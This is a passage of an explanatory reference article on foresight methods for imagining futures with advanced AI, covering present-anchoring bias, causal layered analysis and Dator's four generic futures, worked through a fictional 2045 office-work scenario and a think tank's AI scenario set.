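# Foresight techniques for imagining futures with advanced AI that differ from the present

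## Why imagined futures resemble the present, and what a technique can change

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions, usually without claiming to predict one outcome. Governments, companies and research institutes practise it. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* gives officials 25 potential disruptions to consider for 2030 to 2050, and labels them "not predictions". Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii for decades, argues in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* (1995) that nobody can predict "the future" because it doesn't exist yet, but that researchers can study people's ideas about it.

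The field's main product is the scenario, a description of one possible future, often with the path that leads to it. Herman Kahn took the word from Hollywood, where "screenplay" had replaced it, to describe the stories he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, about how a war might unfold. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tell this history and review more than 400 full and partial definitions. They find more agreement than the field's frequent complaints of confusion suggest. A scenario is a story set in the future that deals with external forces, should be possible and plausible, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives.

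A written scenario usually rests on a less explicit image of the future, the picture of a coming world that a person or group holds, including what they take for granted. The idea owes much to Fred Polak, who wrote in the 1950s for a Europe still paralysed by the war. In *Why Imagine The Future?*, the sociologist Elise Boulding recounts Polak's view that the capacity to picture something "totally other" drives history, and that this capacity was declining. That is a very large claim based on one reading of Western history, but the concept is useful without it, because people act on their images of the future, often hold several conflicting ones at once, and seldom spell them out.

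### How the present gets in

Dator (2009) reports in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, from years of running workshops, that most people, when first asked about the future, answer that "whatever is happening now will continue". People who worry about terrorism imagine a future full of it, and it is hard to get people who don't worry about energy to imagine that they might. Such images are present-anchored, meaning that they start from today's world and change too little of it. They come from familiarity bias, the habit of filling an imagined future with institutions, roles and rates of change already known.

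Psychologists can partly explain why imagined futures resemble the present. People making a judgement under uncertainty often start from whatever comes to mind and adjust until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people tend to stop adjusting too early unless they are able and willing to keep searching. Experiments in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggest that a large adjustment may also simply feel too extreme. When people think about the future, the present is what comes to mind. In nine studies by Givi and Galak (2019), reported in *The 'Future Is Now' Bias*, over 3,800 participants overestimated the chance that a current state of affairs would continue, even when they knew the explicit probabilities. The evidence for this bias is stronger than the evidence that insufficient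 adjustment causes it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to their starting number. They could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants, and they propose discarding the current version of the model. Most of this work concerns single estimates and forecasts, so applying it to whole imagined societies is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

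If people do stop adjusting at the first plausible answer, the field's standards may make the problem worse. Spaniol and Rowland note that intuitive logics, the most prominent school of scenario planning, treats plausibility as its measure of rigour. But people judge plausibility from their present situation, so a group that discards every implausible draft may be discarding the drafts that differ most from the present.

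Writing several scenarios does not by itself stop imagined futures from resembling the present. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), from the UK's Government Office for Science, illustrates the method for civil servants with a grid of two uncertainties: whether the UK leads or follows in innovation, and whether nations are open or closed. The four resulting worlds differ a good deal from one another, but in all of them nations still exist and the UK still competes to innovate. That is probably the right amount of change for most policies. Assuming this much continuity looks less safe for a world with advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or more.

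In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo observes that people reasoning about artificial general intelligence (AGI) picture it by default in a world "basically like the present", although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by the time AGI arrives. One remedy is to reason so abstractly that the details stop mattering. Another is to brainstorm particular changes and check one's reasoning against them, and Kokotajlo compiled a list of possible changes for this purpose. He gives no data for his observation, and it strictly concerns the world into which AGI arrives, but the same habit affects how people picture what comes afterwards.

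Expertise does not seem to protect people much from imagining a future that resembles the present. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything that people do. Cunningham had read or skimmed many arguments about this but had not absorbed them. After finally asking the question, Cunningham concluded that things "would go bananas".

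*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit, 2026) argues that the habit of imagining futures like the present is built into economists' models. Economists let the parameters change but keep the structure: human consumers, secure property, distinct firms, and a clear line between the capital people own and the labour they do. Career incentives may preserve this structure as much as psychology does. An economist commenting on the essay complains that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that incremental changes to the established literature are much easier to publish.

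Kulveit grants that assuming little structural change mostly worked for earlier technologies, even though enthusiasts expected free access to knowledge or instant communication to remake society. Dator also calls continuation a reasonable prediction in many situations for most of human history. The dispute is over whether the assumption also works for advanced AI.

Familiar futures can come from films and novels as well as from the present. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that fiction can widen people's horizons but can also anchor them to extreme and misleading narratives. For instance, stories are easier to follow when the AI has a body, so audiences see robots and androids and think less about algorithms or networks. A group told only to "think differently" may therefore describe a film plot such as a robot uprising, which is nothing like today's world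 but takes little imagination to produce.

### The baseline image

The following scenario is fictional, made up for this reference so that every technique has the same short example to work on.

> In 2045 AI does most office work. People go to their firms three days a week and earn wages for supervising it. The national government taxes the firms to fund a benefit.

This baseline image is not a foolish one. It contains a large technical change and two sensible responses to it, and a newspaper could print it without embarrassment. It also leaves a great deal alone:

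- Firms still exist, with recognisable boundaries and premises that people travel to.
- Paid work still organises the week, and the three-day office attendance is borrowed from the hybrid working of the 2020s.
- People still hold the senior role, which presupposes that they can judge the output of systems that do most of the work.
- AI is still equipment. It owns nothing, wants nothing and buys nothing, and people remain the only consumers.
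- A national government can still find the firms' profits, tax them and enforce property rights.
- The pace of change is still modest. Two decades have transformed the office and, so far as anyone can tell, nothing else.

The scenario also leaves out families, schools, cities, medicine and war. Readers will mostly fill those gaps with what they know. Much of the anchoring in an image of the future comes from what its author never thought to mention.

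Calling the baseline image present-anchored implies that it changes *too little*. Nobody can check that against actual events before 2045, but we can check the image against its own premise. If AI does most office work, the reasons for having offices, wages and firms of the present kind have all weakened, and the scenario includes no new ones. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because coordinating people inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than buying their services on the market. Kulveit points out that AI could sharply lower both costs, with unpredictable effects on how large firms are, or even on whether the concept of a firm remains useful. Firms might come through unchanged, but in the baseline image this is only an assumption.

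### What a technique can do to an image

Futures researchers, psychologists and economists have devised a fair number of techniques to counter this inertia, but these rely on a smaller set of operations. A technique can question the assumptions in an image of the future, force variety, reverse the direction of reasoning, lengthen the causal chains, admit the implausible, or set the image aside and derive a world from theory.

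- Causal layered analysis questions assumptions: a group digs beneath a forecast for the systems, worldviews and myths that make it seem natural.
- Dator's four generic futures force variety: participants have to work through continuation, collapse, discipline and transformation, whichever they find likely.
- Backcasting reverses the reasoning: planners fix a future end state and work backwards to the steps that could produce it, as participants did for AI at a 2024 workshop whose proceedings RAND (2025) published.
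- A premortem also reverses the reasoning: a team supposes that its plan has already failed and explains why.
- A futures wheel lengthens causal chains: participants write down the consequences of a change, then the consequences of those consequences.
- Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios admit the implausible: the group must consider events and early signs that it would normally screen out.
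- Derivation from social science starts from theory: Restrepo (2025), for example, assumes that computers can perform all economically valuable work and deduces that labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

Restrepo's result shows that deriving a future from a model's assumptions can lead far from the baseline image, even when nobody is trying to be imaginative. People in that model may still earn wages, as they do in the fictional 2045, but those wages settle at the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce their work and make up only a tiny share of total income.

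The operations plausibly address different parts of the problem. A theory or a fixed end state can give a new starting point to someone who begins from the wrong place, while a futures wheel with an empty outer ring at least prompts someone who stops too early to continue. This is a guess about how they work, and it would be rash to rely on it given the results of Röseler and colleagues.

### Content effects and accuracy effects

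These techniques could work in either of two senses, which people often confuse. A content effect is a change in what a scenario contains, such as its range, novelty or depth of consequences. An accuracy effect is a change in how well a scenario or forecast matches what later happens. An experimenter can look for a content effect in an afternoon by comparing scenarios from people who used the technique with those from people who did not. Checking for an accuracy effect requires a known outcome, which for the baseline image means waiting until 2045.

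Making a scenario more novel does not necessarily make it more accurate. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, gathered long-range forecasts for RAND. According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, one expert thought that people would breed highly intelligent apes and cetaceans for "low-grade labor"; the technology site Gizmodo gives the forecast date as 2020. This forecast did more than extend the present, and it was wrong. Other forecasts in the study, such as artificial organs and automatic translation, came true, and they may have sounded almost as odd at the time. If a workshop group tried to make its baseline image less familiar by adding specially bred apes to clean the offices, the scenario would become more novel, which is a content effect, but it would almost certainly become a worse forecast.

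Dator's well-known maxim is that "any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous". Even if this is true, most ridiculous ideas could still be useless, and Dator allows that some of them deserve the ridicule. Whether this matters depends on the user. A ministry can test a pension law against odd circumstances without knowing how likely they are, but somebody deciding how much to save for 2045 needs to know which circumstances are likely.

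Rough arithmetic from Kulveit's essay helps show why accuracy is so much harder to achieve. Suppose an analysis takes the conventional view on ten independent questions, any of which could overturn the result, and that the conventional view has a 60% chance of being right on each. The whole analysis then holds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the same made-up figure applies to ten features of today's world that the baseline image retains, the image is almost sure to be wrong about at least one of them.

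A stranger image would not necessarily be more accurate. Suppose one of the ten features, say the national government, is replaced with a specific alternative and the other nine are kept. Even if that alternative were the only one possible, the new scenario would have a probability of 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.4%, which is lower than before. On these numbers, the familiar scenario is very unlikely but still more likely than any other single scenario. Changing a feature makes a scenario more likely only if the replacement is more likely than the original, so a technique that improves accuracy has to identify which features are likely to change, and to what, rather than just generate alternatives.

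The assumption of independence is wrong. Wages, firms and the taxes on firms depend on one another, so if one disappears, the others become less secure. Several of them are therefore more likely to change together, and scenarios that change one institution but leave related ones intact are less plausible, whether they are strange or familiar.

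## Causal layered analysis and the stories beneath a forecast

Causal layered analysis (CLA) is a workshop and research method that offers one possible explanation of why wages, firms and taxes might change together. It assumes that institutions depend on a few shared beliefs, which in turn rest on a story or picture that people rarely examine. A group can replace that story or picture and then ask which institutions would stop making sense.

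The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah, who counts Dator as a mentor, tried the method out in workshops and courses for about six years and then described it in *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998). It has four layers, which he illustrates with world population:

- The litany is the public, unquestioned version of an issue: trends, numbers and headlines, often exaggerated. Here it is overpopulation. People who stop at this layer tend to feel helpless, or to ask why the government doesn't do something.
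- Systemic causes are the economic, political and historical factors that policy institutes write about, such as rising birth rates and a lack of family planning.
- The worldview is the set of assumptions that makes those causes look like the important ones, including ideas about the family and about women's power. Inayatullah looks for structures that are "actor-invariant", meaning that they stay the same whoever is in charge.
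- The myth or metaphor is a story or image that people feel more than they argue for. Somebody who pictures people as creative resources, for instance, will not find a growing population alarming in the usual way.

Analysing a problem at a different layer leads to a different remedy. At a 1993 workshop in Thailand, participants discussed Bangkok's traffic. At the litany layer, they proposed hiring transport consultants. At the systemic layer, they found a shortage of roads and proposed building more. At the worldview layer, they blamed a model of industrial growth, handed down through colonialism, in which wealth and respect belong to the city, so they proposed decentralising the economy to let people stay where they were. At the metaphor layer, they came up with new images of what it means to be Thai, with more value placed on local self-reliance. A traffic model would hardly have produced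 the last two answers, although decentralising the economy is a much vaguer proposal than building a road.

The method takes its suspicion of apparently natural categories from poststructuralism, a body of thought associated with Michel Foucault, which treats them as products of history and power. Before forecasting population, Inayatullah would ask why governments count a "population" and not a community, and why growth rates get more attention than levels of consumption. He takes five tools from this tradition. Deconstruction means examining whom a text favours and whom it silences, and genealogy means tracing how a way of talking came to dominate. Distance means using scenarios to make the present look strange. The other two tools are alternative pasts and futures, and reordering knowledge with categories from other civilisations. He concedes that strict postmodernists would object to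 the whole approach because they regard deconstruction as an anti-method.

Distance matters most for loosening the present's hold on people's thinking, but Inayatullah doesn't consider it enough. He insists that a group must also return from the metaphor to the litany, or its better categories won't lead to wiser policies.

### What a facilitator asks

Inayatullah later wrote a guide for facilitators, also titled *Causal Layered Analysis* (2017). As the group moves down the layers, the facilitator asks roughly these questions. Which headline or number does everybody accept? What causes it? How do the different people involved see the matter, and what does each take for granted? Which proverb or image sums that up? Inayatullah advises facilitators to politely stop participants who have to explain their metaphor at length, because a metaphor that needs explaining isn't working.

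On the way up, the group picks a new metaphor and asks what worldview, systems and headlines would go with it. Staff at a state library replaced their image of themselves as "keeper of the collection" with "innovator in the gardens". The worldview moved from the librarian as expert to librarians and visitors creating things together. The systems came to include workshops and 3D printing, and at the litany layer the budget would depend on how many people came in instead of how many books they borrowed. A session usually produces a table of the layers, with one column for the present and another for the transformed future.

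The guide also describes a game in which different tables of participants play the different layers. In one game, civil servants working on a telework policy discovered that several of them privately thought staff at home would be lazy. At a university event on the same question, nearly everyone favoured working from home except the participant playing a wife and mother, who expected more housework and less freedom with her husband in the house all day. The groups didn't need a theory of myth to uncover these views, but someone had to ask what people believed and someone had to speak for a person the policy had left out.

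### Down from the baseline image

The litany under the baseline image is "AI takes jobs", in a calm version.

At the systemic layer, a group would ask why this loss of work matters and how society copes. Households live on wages, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing those wages. When firms buy AI because it costs less than staff, this tax revenue falls, and the government raises money from the firms to pay a benefit. This account is coherent, and a policy institute could publish it.

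It doesn't explain the three-day office attendance, since a handful of supervisors would cost less. A group that kept asking why might uncover the belief that a person's worth comes from paid work. People who hold this belief will see an adult without a job as a problem to solve, so they will invent a job for that person and call any other income a benefit. The attendance rule might also rest on the suspicion the civil servants admitted to in the telework game.

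Another assumption is that AI's path is already determined. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that rival camps in the AI debate all present it this way, which narrows the policies people consider. The same assumption underlies the baseline image, since nobody in it ever decided that AI should do the office work.

The underlying metaphor is the machine as servant. In it, AI does the work, owns nothing, and needs people to give it orders and check the results. *Culture in the Code* (2026) traces the image back to Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and describes a long line of stories in which artificial beings either serve obediently or turn against their makers. If so, the robot uprising is the other ending of the servant story, and a group that replaces an obedient machine with a rebellious one is still using the same metaphor.

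### Up from a different metaphor

Suppose the group now pictures AI as a new population. They only need to ask what happens when a great many newcomers arrive who can do most jobs. Nobody has to believe that AI is conscious.

Paid work can no longer be the basis of a person's worth, because the newcomers do it better and more cheaply. One replacement is membership: people have standing because they belong to a community, and the political argument is over who else belongs and on what terms. Several institutions then change:

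- Newcomers who can sign contracts sell their work directly. The human supervisor disappears, and courts and insurers deal with bad work.
- Firms lose much of their purpose as employers, so the government taxes the newcomers' earnings instead of the firms.
- The benefit becomes a dividend that human citizens receive because they are members, and it no longer compensates them for lacking a wage.
- Anyone with enough computers can copy an AI in minutes, so a state that would never license births has good reason to license copies.
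- One vote per resident cannot work if a resident can make a thousand copies of itself before polling day.

A rebuilt scenario, just as fictional as the original, might read:

> In 2045 the census counts more AI residents than human ones. AI residents hold contracts, pay income tax and need a permit to copy themselves. Human citizens live on a dividend funded by that tax, and few have an employer.

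| Layer | Baseline image | Rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | AI does most office work | AI residents outnumber human ones |
| Systemic causes | Firms replace staff, pay tax and fund a benefit | AI residents earn, pay tax and fund a dividend, and the state limits copying |
| Worldview | Worth comes from paid work | Standing comes from membership |
| Myth or metaphor | The machine as servant | AI as a new population |

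This is a clear content effect. Employment, firms, tax and welfare have all changed, and the changes fit together, which is more than a group would get by replacing one institution at random. But the rebuilt image still has a census, residence permits, income tax and a nation state, which all came with the metaphor. A metaphor describes something unfamiliar in terms of something familiar, so a group that changes its metaphor may only be exchanging one piece of the present for another, as this group exchanged the office for the immigration system.

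The group's choice of metaphor also determined much of what it imagined. If it had pictured AI as a change in the climate, it would have come up with insurance, forecasting and some equivalent of sea walls, but not AI taxpayers. Another group could have used the same population metaphor and derived forced labour or segregated cities from it. Causal layered analysis doesn't show which metaphor will suit 2045, so there is no reason to expect it to make forecasts more accurate.

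Some groups would never get as far as a new metaphor. Inayatullah's least satisfying session was with the senior managers of an Australian university that was losing government funding. They found it almost impossible to think outside the administrative and capitalist terms that all their jobs depended on. He concluded that "what-if" questions, or more time on emerging issues, might have worked better. Office managers discussing the end of office work would have much the same difficulty.

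### What published applications to AI produced

Farrow (2019), in *To Augment Human Capacity*, applied the method to 5,000 years of AI. The article combines the four layers with a genealogy based on Foucault's idea of discontinuity, that ways of thinking change through breaks as well as gradual accumulation. Farrow traces AI to the human drive to extend mental and physical capacity and gain an advantage, and argues that war, displacement, demographic change and ecological worries have shifted the worldviews beneath it. Over 5,000 years the office looks like a brief episode, which might help a group that can't imagine work without one. But the article's abstract describes a history and mentions no particular futures or comparison with the results of other methods. In a later study, *Extending the Participant's Voice to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation Using Futures Methodology*,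 Farrow used workshops, user stories and the four layers to produce a familiar kind of output, a set of guiding principles for teams that deploy AI.

Dufva and Slotte Dufva (2020) came closer to producing alternative futures in *The itching back of a cyborg*, a paper about AI in general published in an art education journal. They begin with the slogan that AI is "the new electricity". At the systemic layer beneath it, technical progress is said to make industries more competitive and so benefit everyone. The worldview is "capitalism on steroids", and the myth is the *pharmakon*, a Greek word for something that is both remedy and poison. They then rebuild the layers upwards from two other myths. The "eternal cyborg" leads to people upgrading themselves and, eventually, to the singularity. AI "as a part of the ecosystem" leads to a world where people are no longer at the centre and AI is one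 dependent being among many.

The cyborg future is hardly new, as Dufva and Slotte Dufva's references to Ray Kurzweil and Yuval Noah Harari show. The ecosystem future does differ from ordinary reports. The authors contrast their approach with a European report on the future of work that discusses a universal basic income but treats economic growth and technical progress as fixed. But their systemic layer for the ecosystem says only that AI's development is intertwined with planetary, social, economic and political systems. It doesn't mention taxes, courts or employers, so anyone using it to rewrite the baseline image would have to invent nearly everything. The authors present the exercise as an illustration they made at their desks, and they warn that the method may be biased towards staying at the level of analysis.

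Milojević and Inayatullah (2026), in *Love, Power, and Spirit*, present four scenarios:

- In the "Wild West Web", technology companies dominate, wealth concentrates and insecure gig work spreads.
- In "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", cautious governments regulate a little, retrain workers and pay a basic income unevenly.
- In the adaptive future, cooperative AI platforms share wealth globally, and the authors even imagine a world democracy.
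- In the radical future, humans, AI and spirit evolve together.

Newspaper readers will recognise the first two, and the cautious one is quite close to the baseline image. The other two are less familiar, especially the radical one, which includes an idea from a workshop in Thailand for a holographic AI Buddha that gives moral guidance. The radical one covers consciousness in far more detail than funding.

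It is hard to credit the layers with this novelty. The article grew out of personal narratives and past workshops, and the layered table in its conclusion mostly sorts material from earlier in the article. Inayatullah had also co-written an article on the legal rights of robots in 1988, ten years before he published the method, and in 1998 he cited robot rights as an example of a different technique, emerging issues analysis. Neither Milojević and Inayatullah nor Dufva and Slotte Dufva compare their scenarios with any written without the layers.

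*AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (2024) describes a focus group that drew on this tradition. Its organisers report that participants learned something new, but that the outcome was more about the methods than about the future of AI.

### Whether the layers cause one another

Users of causal layered analysis disagree about the direction of causation among its layers. A passage quoted in *Science and Technology*, on the Institute for the Future's blog, points out that the word "causes" implies that given certain conditions, certain other things must follow. MacGill (2015), in *Unravelling the Myth/Metaphor Layer in Causal Layered Analysis*, proposes an order from the bottom up, in which shared metaphors join into myths, myths build worldviews, and worldviews inform the system and then the litany. *Patterns of Patterns* (2021) holds that the layers contain different kinds of causes and that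 none has priority. Inayatullah's guide supports both views, describing each lower level as a deeper cause but also calling causality "decidedly not linear".

The difference matters in practice for the baseline image. People may keep the wage system because they believe that worth comes from paid work, in which case a new metaphor could help to change institutions. Or they may believe this because they have always lived on wages. The belief would then fade some time after wages did, the metaphor would follow events, and economists would be the people to consult about 2045. Khosravi and Miremadi connect the four layers with a basic problem in social science, how to explain what people do in their social context, which a workshop is unlikely to settle.

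*Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science* (2020), a sympathetic critique on a University of Turku blog, makes a similar point. It asks whether explanations at the systemic layer are evidence for a worldview, or whether an analyst must already hold the worldview to give them. The second case risks circularity, because an analyst who already believes that capitalism drives AI will pick out capitalist causes and then find capitalism beneath them. In discussing theories of how science develops, the post also warns that scenarios built on deep principles are "mere nonsense" if the principles don't exist.

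### Whether two analysts would find the same myth

Published readings of AI differ on the myth beneath it. Dufva and Slotte Dufva settle on the *pharmakon*, after also considering AI as a universal cure and as a parasite. Milojević and Inayatullah offer the "surveillance monster" and the "bureaucratic assistant". According to *Patterns of Patterns II* (2023), the innermost myth for some thinkers is the possibility of building artificial general intelligence. Another myth is the servant who may rebel.

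These writers started from different questions, so their disagreement proves little. A fair test, which none of these works reports, would have several analysts work separately from the same litany and ask independent judges how well the resulting myths matched. The layers are also hard to tell apart. Inayatullah acknowledges in his guide that people often confuse worldview with metaphor, and Cowart (2022), in *Living between myth and metaphor*, notes that people often want either to separate myths from metaphors or to merge them.

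An analyst may even uncover a worldview that nobody holds. Virmajoki (2022), in *Understanding Futures of Science*, suspects that this happened with "post-normal science", an influential idea among futures researchers that may be a reaction to a kind of science that never existed. Analysts can guard against this by finding people who hold the belief and asking them about it. That should often be possible because, according to the Turku post, a myth need not be unconscious. Philosophers had repeatedly spelled out some of the convictions that Karl Popper attacked, for example. Inayatullah's guide also calls for more work from academic users than from workshops, including interviews and surveys to find out which metaphor resonates most. Such a survey could show that office workers think of AI as a servant, but not that this belief explains why they have offices.

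The word "myth" is also hard to translate into Chinese. Tang, a doctoral researcher in Taiwan, explains that the usual translations are *shénhuà*, literally stories about gods, and *mísī*, which suggests confused or misguided thinking. Neither fits Inayatullah's meaning, an unconscious assumption about how the world is or should be. Tang showed a list of Inayatullah's examples, such as "Doctor knows best", to five Taiwanese friends with postgraduate degrees. Four saw no connection with *shénhuà*, and the fifth saw one only by using a Western idea of myth. The sample is very small, but the dictionary definitions of the two words are enough to show the problem.

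Tang proposes splitting the concept into core beliefs and heroic myths. A core belief is a deeply rooted understanding of how society operates, whether or not evidence supports it. A heroic myth gives people an example to follow. For instance, a passenger who tackled a knife attacker on the Taichung metro in 2024 said that a hero from a Japanese animated series had inspired him. "Worth comes from paid work" would be a core belief, which leaves core beliefs hard to distinguish from worldviews. But Tang's revision adds a useful way to test a supposed myth, by checking whether it guides what anyone does. Tang thinks many workshop metaphors fail this test, including an international police department's picture of itself as "a toothless tiger", which only restates the complaint.

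Defenders of the method reply that such tests miss its purpose. Inayatullah writes that the layers are meant to help people think in new ways, so arguing over what belongs in which layer defeats the point. He says the answers are neither right nor wrong. When Chris Riedy and Richard Slaughter tried to fit the method into a larger "integral" framework, he objected in *Theory and practice in transformation* that the strength of futures studies is its pluralism. He adds that the method doesn't forecast, and that perhaps futures studies shouldn't either.

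The reply answers much of the criticism, though whether accuracy is the right standard for foresight is a wider dispute. A group that only wants alternatives can use the servant metaphor without proving that it causes anything, and two groups that find different myths will have more alternatives between them. The reply doesn't address the first benefit on Inayatullah's list, that the method "expands the range and richness of scenarios". Researchers could test this claim about the method's effect on content by giving similar groups the same task with and without the layers. The 1998 article supports it with five cases, one worked out by logic and four from workshops, none with a comparison group.

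## Four generic futures and the variety of a scenario set

A group that uses causal layered analysis chooses its own new metaphor and may well choose a comfortable one. Jim Dator's method gives participants less choice. He sorts images of the future into four classes, which he calls generic futures: continuation, collapse, discipline and transformation. In his workshops, the organisers assign each person to one of these futures, however unlikely that person finds it.

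### How Dator arrived at four

Dator at first expected good data and good models to reveal the one true future. Instead he kept meeting forecasters who contradicted each other but all made sense once he accepted their premises. Some expected new technology to create a post-industrial society, some expected overpopulation and exhausted resources, and others ignored both and wrote about space settlement or gender.

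So Dator started collecting images of the future. In his 2009 paper, he lists his sources as corporate and public plans, politicians' statements, laws, opinion polls, science fiction, the speculative last chapters of books on other subjects, and whatever his students and audiences told him. He concluded that all of these images fit into four groups, apart from two kinds that he set aside: "flat" images of societies where hardly anything changes, and the belief that the future is in God's hands. He gives no counts, so the claim rests on his long experience.

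Each class covers a great many specific futures that share basic assumptions. High, medium and low forecasts of economic growth all belong to one class, because they only vary the same set of variables. Dator (2017), in *Manoa's images of the futures*, restated the four in a keynote speech, with more about what the people who hold each image believe. Together the two texts give roughly these assumptions:

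| Class | Growth | Limits | Values | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The purpose of government and education; if it has stopped, it must restart | Science and cheap energy push them back | Prosperity and progress | Makes growth possible |
| Collapse | Destroys what it depends on, or a shock ends it | People overshoot them | Greed has crowded out ethics, though a simpler life may restore them | Leaves a closely connected world fragile |
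| Discipline | Undesirable, unsustainable or both | People accept them and share what there is | A creed or a place matters more than possessions | Has postponed the limits but cannot remove them |
| Transformation | Gives way to abundance and leisure | Humanity outgrows them, on Earth and then in space | New, and perhaps no longer human | Changes people themselves |

Two of the names can mislead. Dator mostly uses Discipline to mean voluntary obedience to a higher cause, though the name suggests a police state. His example is the Science Council of Canada, which tried in the late 1970s to turn a "consumer society" into a "conserver society". He doesn't mean Collapse to be the worst case. Some people long for an end to the rat race, and Dator points out that lawyers, doctors and soldiers already make a good living from other people's disasters.

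He goes further and says that in the long run all four classes are equally probable. This is hard to defend, because the probabilities then depend on how the futures are divided into classes. With four classes, each has a 25% chance. If somebody splits transformation into futures where people control the AI and futures where they don't, there are five classes with a 20% chance each, and transformation as a whole rises from 25% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything. Taking all four classes equally seriously is a sensible rule for a workshop, but it isn't an estimate of their probabilities.

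### What happens in a Manoa workshop

The "Manoa School" takes its name from the University of Hawaii's main campus. Its workshops normally look 20 to 50 years ahead and have seven steps, of which the four futures are the fourth. Participants first discuss their community's past, their complaints about the present, and what is likely to be new in the future. After considering the four futures, they describe a future they would prefer, decide what to do about it now, and set up a permanent way to continue the work.

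In the fourth step, each group of up to ten people receives a description of one future and doesn't see the other three. The instructions compare being placed in that future to being born somewhere: "Love it, because you can't leave it." Participants discuss what most people do in this world, which of today's worries have disappeared, and which new ones have replaced them. They judge how probable and desirable the future is only after this discussion, and then name five things to do now to bring about the good parts and five to prevent the bad ones.

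The order of the questions matters because a group that judges plausibility first can discard an unfamiliar world before anyone has thought about living in it. Here, participants have to describe the world in detail before they may object to it.

The most elaborate version took place in August 2006, at the start of a project on Hawaii's sustainability. Organisers fitted out rooms at a convention centre as the four futures, with sounds, objects and "representatives from the future", then led more than 500 unprepared residents into them. Each group spent 45 minutes in one future and then 45 in another. Dator's paper describes the day in detail but doesn't report whether anybody's image of the future changed.

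### The baseline image four times over

The baseline image is already a continuation image, although a rather timid one. It says nothing about growth, which is the whole point of the class. A bolder version, as fictional as the others below, might read:

> In 2045 AI does nearly all office work, and the economy is four times as large as in 2025. People go to their firms one day a week and earn high wages for approving the AI's work. The government taxes the firms lightly and still pays everyone a generous benefit.

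An economy that quadruples in twenty years grows by about 7% a year. A group given this version has to work out who buys the extra output, since people are still the only consumers, and why firms would pay so well for one day of approval. The original image has the same problems, but they are smaller and easier to miss.

Under collapse:

> In 2045 most offices are empty. Ten years ago the AI systems that ran payroll, freight and banking failed within a week of one another, and too few people remembered how to do the work. Towns now keep their own accounts, and anyone who can keep a ledger or repair a pump lives well.

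The group now has to ask what the baseline image depended on. Its supervisors may be a weaker safeguard than they appear, because someone who has approved a machine's accounts for twenty years may not be able to keep accounts themselves. A tax on firms funds the benefit, so the benefit would run out just when people lost their wages.

Under discipline:

> In 2045 AI could do most office work, but the law confines it to medicine and the power grid. People work four days a week because voters chose useful work over more goods. They own less than their parents did, and most would vote the same way again.

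This is the only version in which what AI can do clearly differs from what people let it do. The group must decide who enforces the law, and what happens when a neighboring country has no such law and sells cheaper insurance.

Under transformation:

> In 2045 nobody supervises AI, because nobody can follow what it does. Machines provide free food, housing and care, and children learn about wages in history lessons. Some people have joined their minds to AI systems, and the courts no longer agree on what counts as a person.

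With prices, wages and taxes gone, the group needs another way to settle who gets what. Machines could build everyone a house, but they couldn't put every house on the same stretch of beach, so somebody or something would have to decide who lives there.

The four versions cover a much wider range than the original. In one, the law keeps AI out of the office, and in another there is no reason to have an office. But the instructions guarantee this variety, so it is poor evidence that participants have become more imaginative. The versions are also less novel than they look, because Dator found his classes by collecting images that people already held, and one of his stated goals is for others to experience such images. Somebody who has only ever thought about continuation will learn a lot from this, and more than a group that already argues about collapse and transformation every week.

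### Sorting an existing set of scenarios

Dator insists that a set of futures should include at least one from each class. The scheme therefore also works as a test of coverage. Sorting existing scenarios into the classes shows whether any class is empty. A good set to try is *The future of AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published in July 2025. It contains five scenarios with two endings each.

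The Centre's team worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025, beginning with 25 parameters that could affect important decisions about AI. They cut these to nine, looking for factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, among them the US, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits.

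They then used morphological analysis, a method that lists the possible states of each parameter and examines the combinations. The UK government also used it for its 2030 AI scenarios. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team pruned these by ruling out certain pairs and triplets of states. For example, they excluded every combination in which governments are in an AI arms race but AI research is not automated. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They grouped what remained into about ten storylines, and twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but the experts persuaded them to add a long stand-off.

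The Centre for Future Generations is open about how much judgement this involved. The team left out worlds where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because they thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because they thought such worlds unlikely. They also chose not to give probabilities.

The Centre didn't use Dator's classes, and the following sorting is this reference's own:

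| Scenario and ending | Closest class | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | Continuation | Little |
| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | Continuation | Cyberattacks overwhelm many services before governments respond |
| Big AI: The agent economy | Continuation | Little |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | Continuation | The US booms while Europe struggles to keep services running |
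| Diplomacy: Licensed utopia | Continuation | Strict licensing looks like discipline |
| Diplomacy: Unstable pause | Discipline | The restraint comes from fear and is already weakening |
| Arms race: Hot war | Collapse | The story stops before the outcome |
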